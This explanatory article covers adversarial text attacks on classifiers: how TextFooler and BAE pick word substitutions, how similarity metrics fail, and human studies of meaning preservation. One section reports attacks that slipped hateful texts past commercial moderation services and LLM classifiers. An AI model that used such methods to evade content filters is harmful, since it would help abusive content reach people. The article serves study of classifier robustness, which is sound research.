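# Adversarial Text Attacks and Community Evasive Language: Fooling Classifiers While Keeping the Meaning

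## What is an adversarial text, and what does keeping the meaning require?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. It may label film reviews positive or negative, flag toxic comments, or, in the case of an AI-text detector, label a text as written by a person or a machine. An adversarial text, or adversarial example, is a text that someone has altered within stated limits so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual limit is semantic preservation, which means the altered text must keep the meaning of the original. Researchers have written many algorithms that search for such alterations, and they call the model under attack the victim classifier.

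People also get past classifiers without any algorithm. On social media they write "seggs" for "sex" or "clock app" for "TikTok", expecting other users to understand and automated moderation to miss it. This wording is called algospeak. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) distinguish it from engineered attacks because it is organic, community-driven and dependent on context that writer and reader share.

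### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

Most classifiers produce a score before they assign a label. A toxicity classifier might give a comment 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform chooses a threshold above which it hides the comment. A low threshold catches more toxic comments but also more innocent ones. An attacker only has to bring the score below the threshold. Where there are several categories, the classifier picks the one with the highest score, and a very small change can be enough to make it pick another. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a news classifier that put a sentence about the township of Soweto in the category World with 57% confidence. The attack replaced the last letter of "mood" with a capital P, and the classifier then chose Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

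Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often evaluate classifiers with the AUC, which does not depend on it. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an alteration that works. Accuracy after attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still labels correctly once every successful alteration is in place. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack on those 90 succeeds on 60. The attack success rate is 67%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 30%. Both figures depend on what counts as an alteration that works, which is harder to decide for text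 than for images.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. In the standard illustration, retold in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The classifier then labels it a gibbon with high confidence, though a person still sees the same panda.

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, defines the attacker's problem as finding, among all inputs x′ that get a different label from the original x, the one with the smallest distance ‖x − x′‖. This is straightforward for images. Pixels are numbers, so the attacker can measure distance by subtracting one image from another. The attacker can also compute a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each number so that the classifier's error grows fastest. Words can't be nudged this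 way because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie", and it is unclear what number should represent the distance between two sentences.

HotFlip applies gradients to text by representing each character as a row of zeros with a single one in it. Swapping a letter moves the one to another position, and the gradient estimates how much each possible swap would raise the error. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank all the swaps, whereas a naive search would have to run the classifier on every candidate.

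That method is a white-box attack because it needs the classifier's parameters. A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs. TextFooler, a much-studied black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms, deletes the words of a sentence one at a time and measures how much the classifier's score changes. It then replaces the most influential words first, until the classifier's label changes. TextFooler therefore needs the scores, but Xu and colleagues point out that a deployed classifier may reveal only its labels. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. Someone trying to post an offensive message learns only whether it got through, and is unlikely to make the hundreds of submissions that many published algorithms make.

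The other difference from images is that people can nearly always see when a text has been changed, and no algorithm removes this difference. With images, as Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) observe in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, one can put the original and its adversarial version side by side and ask people whether they see any difference. In text, a changed word is visible, so the limit on what an attacker may do has to be something other than "too small to notice."

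### A definition with four constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a definition that leaves room for different limits. Let F be the classifier and x a text that F labels correctly. The attacker looks for an altered text x_adv that passes two kinds of test:

- a goal G(F, x_adv), which is true when the classifier has failed in the way the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label.
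- constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each of which compares x with x_adv and is either true or false.

An altered text is a successful adversarial example when it achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies every constraint. The constraints that apply depend on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four families and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

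| Constraint | What it requires | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The characters stay mostly the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader does not suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

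A text can easily meet one constraint and fail another. The "winter" line is grammatical and looks untouched, but it has lost the original meaning. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning but is recognizably altered, because Shakespeare never used the word. Attacks that misspell words usually sacrifice correct spelling and grammar, and they rely on readers being able to work out the intended words.

Non-suspicion is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may pass in a small child's homework but look odd in an academic paper. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care. Tonni and colleagues add that suspicion comes in degrees. They show a film review in which one attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typo. Another attack made the same review begin "complied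 with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is hard to explain as a typo.

### What the similarity scores miss

An attack may test thousands of candidate sentences, too many for people to read, so the semantics constraint is usually written as a formula. The constraint C(x, x_adv) is true when a similarity score S(x, x_adv) is at least some threshold ε. How well it preserves meaning depends on how accurately S measures similarity in meaning.

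The oldest measure, edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), does not account for meaning. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes four. Turning "Shall I" into "Am I gonna" takes more than twice as many, so by this measure the line that reverses Shakespeare's meaning is closer to the original than the line that keeps it. Even a single edit can change the meaning. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, cite earlier work on image generators in which changing one character produced a different English word, and the generator drew a different object. In some of their own experiments, they adopt that work's remedy, a rule that no alteration may create a new English word.

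A sentence encoder comes closer to measuring meaning. It is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) reports that some attacks accept any rewriting that scores at least 0.8, while others accept scores as low as 0.5.

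Passing such a threshold doesn't guarantee that a sentence has kept its meaning. In an example from Morris, "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" have a USE similarity of 0.93. The classifier had to decide whether the sentence followed from another one about two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly answered yes for the original and found a contradiction in the altered version, but an attack relying on USE would have counted the changed answer as a success. The problem is worse in long texts, where swapping a single word barely changes the vector, so TextFooler compares only a window of 15 words around each change.

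*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two sentences word by word. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, to produce a vector for each word in its context, then matches each word in either sentence to the most similar word in the other. Averaging the similarities of these matches over the words of the original gives recall (R), averaging them over the words of the new sentence gives precision (P), and the usual final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A paraphrase such as "consumers prefer imported cars" can therefore score well against "people like foreign cars", although the two share only one word. In practice, raw scores fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them against the average score of randomly paired sentences.

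BERTScore handles opposites poorly. "Happiness" and "anger" appear in similar sentences, so a model that learns words from their context gives them similar vectors. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for two sentences that differed only in those two words. Negation causes the same problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test on 20 sentence pairs in which both BERTScore and a sentence encoder gave high similarity to a sentence and its negation. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) still names negation as a main weakness of such scores, and uses a large language model as judge instead.

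Morris measured how much this matters for attacks. He ran an ordinary synonym attack under each score, then a second attack on the score itself, which replaced at least three words with their antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. A good score should accept many of the synonym swaps at thresholds that still reject the antonyms. USE did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though neither did especially well. Synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given threshold, so most of the errors that attacks provoke are probably real errors of the classifier. The ranking of the two scores is less certain than these results suggest, because BERTScore did better on a set of sentence pairs built to share most of their words while often differing in meaning. It separated true paraphrases from false ones with an AUC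 of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for USE, and neither is far above guessing. Morris guesses that BERTScore works better when one or two words change and USE when more do.

A similarity score thus comes from a second model that makes its own errors, and an attack that searches hard enough for texts that pass it will find some of those errors. Researchers have to ask people to find out whether they agree that the meaning has survived.

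### Three tasks in which meaning plays different parts

How much a change in meaning matters depends on what the classifier is for. In sentiment classification, the correct label depends on the meaning. Xu and colleagues point out that attacks would be trivial without a rule about labels, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and the classifier would correctly change its label. An altered review therefore counts only if a human reader would still give it the original label, which they think no automatic measure can determine. This rule allows some changes in meaning. For example, HotFlip replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence calling *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse film. The praise became stronger but the review stayed negative, so the attack was valid. With strict limits on word replacements, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 such attacks using one or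 two swaps, about 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

An attacker spreading toxicity or misinformation has a message to deliver. If an edited insult no longer reads as an insult, the classifier is right to let it through and the attacker has gained nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers in these settings need to evade the filter and get the content across using few resources, while small edits and good grammar are secondary. An obvious misspelling is therefore acceptable if readers can still make out the word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Tonni and colleagues make a similar point about phishing emails, which have to look plausible to the recipient.

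In AI-text detection, the correct label is the text's origin, so an attack can change the meaning without changing the label. Suppose a humanising attack rewrites a machine-written essay so that a detector takes it for human, and in the process changes "summer" to "winter" throughout. A machine still wrote the essay, so the detector is still wrong, and the attack is a full success as measured by the attack success rate. But the change in meaning harms whoever wanted to use the text, such as a student whose essay no longer answers the question or a seller whose fake review now praises the wrong product. Morris and colleagues mention a task where the reverse can happen. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

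## How does BAE choose which words to change?

BAE (BERT-based Adversarial Examples) is a black-box attack that alters a text one word at a time until the classifier's prediction changes. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) based it on TextFooler and mainly changed the source of the new words. TextFooler looks up synonyms in a fixed set of word vectors, while BAE hides a word and uses BERT to predict what could fill the gap.

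### How TextFooler picks its synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler and gave a formula for its first step, ranking the words by deletion. Let F_Y(X) be the score that the classifier gives the correct label Y for a text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the same text without the word wᵢ. The importance of wᵢ is the drop in score that its deletion causes:

Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

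If deleting a word is enough to change the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the ranking. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when" because swapping them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler then takes the most important word and finds up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. It uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that would lower the sentence's USE similarity to the original below a threshold. If any of the remaining candidates change the classifier's prediction, TextFooler uses the one among them that keeps the similarity highest. If none do, it uses the one that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next most important word.

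This cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about a sixth of the words changed. The attack needed 166 queries on average for these sentences, which had about 20 words each, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

The fixed vectors are a weakness because each word has only one, whatever sentence it appears in. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor". "Poor" can also mean short of money, so a method that looks only at the word may replace it with "broke", which is also an adjective but makes no sense for service. "Terrible" would have kept the meaning. In one of their tests, TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". The classifier labeled the new version negative, but few readers would take it for a normal sentence.

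### BAE step by step

BERT's training in filling in hidden words makes it a masked language model, and BAE uses this ability to find replacements that suit the sentence. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the correct label falls. This gives the order in which to attack the words.
2. Take the highest-ranked word that remains and put a mask in its place.
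3. Collect BERT's 50 most probable words for the gap.
4. Discard fragments of words, stop words and words that are a different part of speech from the original. For sentiment classifiers, discard antonyms as well. Then discard any word that brings the USE similarity below 0.8.
5. Try each remaining word in the gap and run the classifier. If one or more of them flip the verdict, keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original, and stop.
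6. If none flips it, keep the word that lowers the correct label's probability the most and return to step 2. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

The filters in step 4 are necessary because BERT predicts a replacement without access to the original word. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap just as naturally. A fixed vector does depend on the original word, though it ignores the rest of the sentence, and some later attacks have gone back to fixed vectors for this reason. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), for example, targets models that process images and text together and takes its synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler.

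The 0.8 threshold is also looser than it sounds. The version of BAE in TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, has comments quoting an email from one of BAE's authors. According to the email, BAE compared only a window of 15 words around each change, as TextFooler does. For texts shorter than the window, it lowered the threshold to 0.1, which accepts almost anything. It also compared each new text with the one from the previous step instead of the original, so small losses of meaning could add up. The Amazon reviews in BAE's test set average about ten words, so for a typical review the antonym filter was the main safeguard against replacing "good" with "bad".

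TextAttack's version of BAE compares every change with the original text, but it too skips this check for short texts. It also covers only word replacement, one of BAE's four modes. A later study that runs BAE from this library therefore tests a somewhat different attack from the 2020 version.

BAE computes the ranking in step 1 only once, at the start, although every replacement changes the context of the other words. Deleting a word also changes the context. For example, removing "not" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, so the change in score reflects the new meaning as much as the importance of "not". In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that such ranking errors make TextFooler's attacks less successful. Their method still ranks words by deletion, but it first changes more words than its limit allows and then restores the ones whose replacement mattered least.

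Ranking by deletion also takes many queries, one for each word. When Liu and colleagues allowed TextFooler only 100 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 47.1% of short film reviews but 7.1% of long ones. With a 200-word review, the attack would reach that limit before it finished the ranking.

### One review, worked through

Garg and Ramakrishnan report that BAE changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", and that a BERT classifier then labelled the review negative. They do not give the steps in between, so the probabilities, similarities and rejected words below are invented for illustration.

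Suppose the classifier gives the original a 0.97 probability of being positive. Deleting "great" lowers the probability to 0.71, a drop of 0.26, and deleting only "perfect" lowers it to 0.78, a drop of 0.19. Deleting "service" or "server" makes almost no difference. BAE therefore starts with "great", then moves to "perfect".

| Text with the gap | Candidate | Probability of positive | Similarity to the original | Result |
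|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our server was ___ and we had perfect service | terrible | not tested | not tested | Discarded as an antonym |
| | waiting | not tested | not tested | Discarded as a verb |
| | excellent | 0.96 | 0.97 | Passed over |
| | decent | 0.62 | 0.93 | Kept, as the lowest probability |
| Our server was decent and we had ___ service | excellent | 0.55 | 0.92 | Passed over |
| | good | 0.41 | 0.86 | Flips the verdict |
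| | outstanding | 0.46 | 0.90 | Flips the verdict and is kept |

In the first gap, no candidate brings the probability below 0.5, so BAE keeps "decent", which lowers it the most. In the second gap, two candidates bring it below 0.5. "Good" lowers it further, but BAE chooses "outstanding" because, among candidates that flip the classifier's prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

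The whole attack would take at most about 110 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and up to 50 for each gap. The new review is less enthusiastic, since "decent" is much weaker than "great", but a person would still call it positive. The review is nine words long, shorter than the 15-word window, so the similarity threshold would have had almost no effect.

### Replacing, inserting, or both

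BAE can also add words. It places the mask to the left or right of an important word instead of over it, and BERT predicts a word for the new position. This gives four modes, which Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate with the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises".

| Mode | What it does at each chosen word | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | Replaces the word | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
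| BAE-I | Inserts a word beside it | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| BAE-R/I | Either replaces it or inserts a word beside it | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises |
| BAE-R+I | Replaces it, then inserts a word beside the replacement | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises |

The classifier labelled all four versions negative, even the ones that had gained words like "lovely" and "pleasant".

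Insertion keeps the similarity score high because every word of the original is still there, in the same order, but the meaning can still change. Adding "hardly" before "good" negates it, yet sentence encoders often give a sentence and its negation a high similarity. BAE's stop-word filter blocks "not" but would let "hardly" through. The similarity scores for BAE-R+I therefore call for some caution. They were higher than those for BAE-R in every test, although human readers found the BAE-R+I sentences less natural.

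Allowing BAE to insert words strengthened the attack more than allowing it to replace them. In attacks on BERT, 24.3% of the film-review test sentences withstood BAE-R but not BAE-R/I, so a successful attack on them needed at least one insertion. Only 12.9% withstood BAE-I but not BAE-R/I. On 5.7% of the sentences, BAE-R and BAE-I both failed but BAE-R/I succeeded.

### What the automatic results show

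Garg and Ramakrishnan tested the four modes on seven datasets and three kinds of classifier. These are their results for a BERT classifier on Amazon product reviews. The attack success rates are calculated from the accuracies.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate | Average USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | – |
| TextFooler | 30% | 69% | 0.787 |
| BAE-R | 36% | 63% | 0.772 |
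| BAE-I | 20% | 79% | 0.922 |
| BAE-R/I | 11% | 89% | 0.899 |
| BAE-R+I | 14% | 85% | 0.830 |

The test set had only 100 reviews, so the six-point gap between TextFooler and BAE-R is just six reviews. But BAE-R reduced BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of questions sorted by type.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because the classifier and the model that supplies the words both started as the same BERT model. Words that BERT considers likely in a gap may do little to change how a BERT classifier represents the sentence. The results for two older kinds of neural network fit this explanation. BAE-R lowered their accuracy more than TextFooler did in 13 of 14 comparisons. On the Amazon reviews, BAE-R cut one network's accuracy from 82% to 16%, while TextFooler cut it to 42%.

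Garg and Ramakrishnan also write that all the BAE attacks had higher average similarity than TextFooler. This is true of their results for the two older networks but not for BERT. Against BERT, BAE-R had lower similarity than TextFooler on five of the seven datasets, including Amazon, and BAE-R+I had lower similarity on two. BAE-R was worse than TextFooler in both accuracy and similarity on four datasets.

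Against the strongest classifier in the study, choosing replacements with BERT did not by itself make the attack better by these measures. Most of the improvement came from inserting words, the change for which similarity scores are likely to be too high. BERT's replacements did make the sentences seem more natural to human readers.

### Word substitution after 2020

BAE's results are six years old, and both attacks and classifiers have advanced since then. Researchers still use TextFooler and BAE as baselines, but newer searches can lower accuracy further. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%.

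BERT-style classifiers remain easy to fool unless they are trained to resist attacks. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler against BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on sentences from film reviews. The attack cut the accuracy of all three from above 91% to below 9%.

Deployed moderation services did little better. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) attacked two commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's omni-moderation, and the open-source classifier TweetHate. They used 120 machine-written hateful texts that all three had flagged. TextFooler got 88% of the attacked texts past Perspective, 92% past omni-moderation and 99% past TweetHate. It changed between 11% and 14% of the words, and the average USE similarity was at least 0.86.

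TextFooler can replace the word that names the group a message attacks, so some of these successes may have produced messages that no longer identify their target. When Becker and colleagues barred it from changing such words, the success rates fell to 77%, 83% and 93%.

The attack also made more than 200 queries per text on average and relied on seeing the classifier's score each time. Becker and colleagues tested what happens without that access by training a local imitation of each classifier, attacking the imitation and submitting only the finished text to the real one. Success rates ranged from 21% to 52%, which suggests that much of TextFooler's strength comes from seeing the scores.

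Commercial large language models used as classifiers usually return only an answer, without those scores. BAE would then have no probabilities for ranking the words in step 1 or for choosing among unsuccessful candidates in step 6. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) instead asked the model how confident it was, on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest", and turned the replies into rough probabilities. Their attack selects up to five words at random instead of ranking them, and tries synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors.

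On film-review sentences, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 18% against Mistral-7B, two fairly small open models. Its highest success rate was 46%, against Llama-3-8B on yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. Word substitution without feedback succeeded less than 4% of the time on the same models, so even crude confidence estimates helped a great deal. However, the attack still makes the kind of awkward substitutions that BAE was designed to avoid. In one example, it changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women".

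Liu and colleagues used no feedback from the victim model in their search. They ran it on a group of smaller classifiers and submitted only the ten most promising texts to the victim, counting the attack as a success if any of them fooled it. Against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded on 32% to 42% of news items and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. A similar attack based on TextFooler succeeded only 9% to 17% of the time.

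Larger models have been much more resistant to small edits that are not tailored to them. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested PromptAttack, an existing method in which a language model makes typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases the text without analysing what led to the classifier's prediction. It fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B at most 1.15% of the time on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news.

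Their own attack first infers what the verdict is probably based on, then rewrites the text to address it, in up to eight rounds. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 47% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. Because it can rewrite whole sentences, its success does not show that a guided search over single words, like BAE's, would work on a model of that size. None of these experiments with large language models ran BAE, and GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026.

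Some evidence suggests that synonyms still affect newer models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a language model replaced words in benchmark questions with synonyms, without searching for versions that would cause errors. On a test of general knowledge, this changed the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more than rearranging the sentences did. However, these were exam questions rather than texts to classify, and a synonym can make a question harder or change its meaning.

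*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found an example of this in a language model that graded students' answers. Synonym swaps reduced the reliability of its grades more than typos or paraphrases did. But in some of the answers it marked wrong, the swap had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so some of its apparent errors were reasonable grades for worse answers.

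## Do people agree that the meaning survives?

People mostly don't agree that the meaning survives, at least when an attack replaces words. In the studies that asked people directly whether a change preserved the meaning, no word-replacement attack with its usual settings reached an average rating of "agree". People do better at the simpler task of labeling the altered text correctly, which is all that most researchers have tested. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three had no human judges, and most of the others had fewer than ten. By their count, only the TextFooler paper asked about meaning, and it had two judges.

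### Can readers still give the right label?

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE mainly by asking people to label reviews. They took 100 reviews from each of three datasets and shuffled them with the altered versions that had fooled a BERT classifier, and three annotators decided whether each text was positive or negative. The annotators chose the correct label for 90% to 96% of the originals. They did so for 84% to 85% of the texts altered by BAE-R, which replaces words, 79% to 84% of those altered by BAE-R+I, which also inserts them, and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler.

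The annotators also rated how natural each text was, from 1 (surely altered) to 5 (surely original), judging by its grammar and how well it fitted with other reviews from the same source. On two of the datasets, the originals averaged 4.3, BAE-R 3.9, BAE-R+I 3.7 and TextFooler 3.3.

BAE-R thus did better than BAE-R+I on both human measures, while USE similarity ranked BAE-R+I higher. The gap in sentiment accuracy was only one to five points, which is small for 100 reviews per dataset, but BAE-R was ahead on all three datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as evidence against relying on USE. But their annotators never compared an altered review with its original, so the study can't show whether anything beyond the sentiment survived.

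Some attacks reduce readers' accuracy much less. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed crowd workers 600 news items. HotFlip had altered half of them, changing characters until a classifier got the topic wrong. The workers' median accuracy in naming the topic was 87.5% on the untouched items and 85.7% on the altered ones. HotFlip typically changed about 4% of the characters and could not turn one known word into another, so readers could usually work out the original word.

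Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, got a similar result with synonyms. Their white-box attack represents the text as a vector and picks the synonym that moves it furthest towards the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes. They had five workers label each of 100 IMDB film reviews and each altered version. The majority label was correct for 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews.

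The same attack lowered accuracy on news items from 90% to 81%. The difference from the film reviews probably has to do with length. The reviews averaged 258 words and the attack replaced about 3% of them, so a reader puzzled by eight odd words still had some 250 others to go by. The news items averaged 43 words, and the attack replaced about 15% of them.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found larger losses in a survey of 378 adults, who read reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-replacement attacks had altered some reviews to fool a classifier. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 89% of the original reviews and 72% of the altered ones. For reviews altered by BAE and for those altered by CLARE, a later attack that also uses a masked language model, they were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

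### A kept label and a lost meaning

A reader can label a text correctly without getting the rest of its message. Sentiment classifiers usually have two labels, so any two favourable reviews get the same label, whatever they praise. In one of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples, the attack changed "Ready to bet on alternative energy?" to "Prepare to depend on alternative energy?". These are different questions, though most readers would file both under the same news topic.

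After the labelling task, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants altered texts next to their originals and asked whether the meaning was preserved, with the options 1 (no), 2 (somehow), 3 (almost) and 4 (yes). They also asked how clear the meaning of each text was, from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear), and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. The table gives the overall results and those for five of the attacks. Kuleshov is a synonym attack named after its first author. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of altered texts by combining and mutating the most promising ones.

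| Texts | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Clarity (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – | 3.44 | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 2.60 | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.64 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.88 | 55.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 2.71 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5% |

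Readers labelled the Kuleshov texts almost as accurately as the originals, but on average they thought the meaning had survived only "somehow". Texts with more altered words were less clear and kept less of the original meaning, but readers labelled them no less accurately. An experiment that checks only the label would miss this loss.

The results for BAE and CLARE were the opposite of Kuleshov's. Readers suspected them less often than most of the other attacks but gave them the lowest ratings for meaning, probably because both choose words to fit the surrounding text rather than to match the original word.

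FGA leads partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. They sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, but FGA never changes more than 20%, so its texts were more lightly edited than those of most other attacks. Because of the even sampling, the overall averages also don't describe the attacks' typical output.

### Rating whole passages and single words

Three years earlier, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers a passage and its altered version side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset.

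Workers' ratings of whether the meaning was preserved averaged 3.28 for TextFooler, close to "not sure", and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Morris and colleagues proposed counting an altered text as preserving meaning only if it averages at least 4, or "agree". Some failures are obvious, as when TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". But the workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

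Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had workers judge one word replacement at a time. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, and another 100 pairs shown in 11-word fragments. Workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Ten people rated each isolated word pair, and five rated each pair of fragments.

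| Attack | Source of the new words | Rating without context (1–7) | Rating in context (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet, a database of synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 1.64 | 1.85 |

The drop for PWWS suggests that many of its replacements were synonyms for a different sense of the original word. BAE got the lowest ratings even though the version in this study required a USE similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack. The stricter threshold made BAE succeed less often, but the replacements that passed it were no closer in meaning.

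An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. They called a replacement valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack valid if every replacement in it was. Let q be the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. Then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

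The share of valid attacks falls quickly as more words are replaced. If 24% of replacements are valid, then 24% of one-word attacks are valid, but only about 6% of two-word attacks and 1.4% of three-word attacks. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning.

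The 96% figure is less reliable than the ratings themselves because it depends on some strong assumptions. The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate generous, partly because people probably become less willing to accept a sentence as the changes add up. But the estimate could also be too harsh. If some texts are easier to reword than others, valid replacements will cluster in those texts, and more attacks will consist entirely of valid replacements than the formula predicts. A passage can also keep its main point despite one poorly chosen word.

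BAE did poorly in both later studies, but in its own evaluation readers labelled BAE-R's texts more accurately than TextFooler's. One possible reason for the conflict is that both later teams ran the TextAttack version of BAE. The only safeguard Hauser and colleagues mention in that version is the sentence-similarity threshold. Without the antonym filter, BAE could replace praise with criticism, and readers would then rightly give the text the opposite label.

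### How the question changes the answer

Two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the crowd-work platform that several of these studies used, has a ready-made questionnaire that asks how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues warn that it favours synonym attacks, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, so they asked whether the meaning was preserved instead. Hauser and colleagues add that workers comparing two long documents may not look closely enough to notice a few changed words. Neither team reports asking people both questions about the same texts, so it is uncertain how much the choice of question affects the results.

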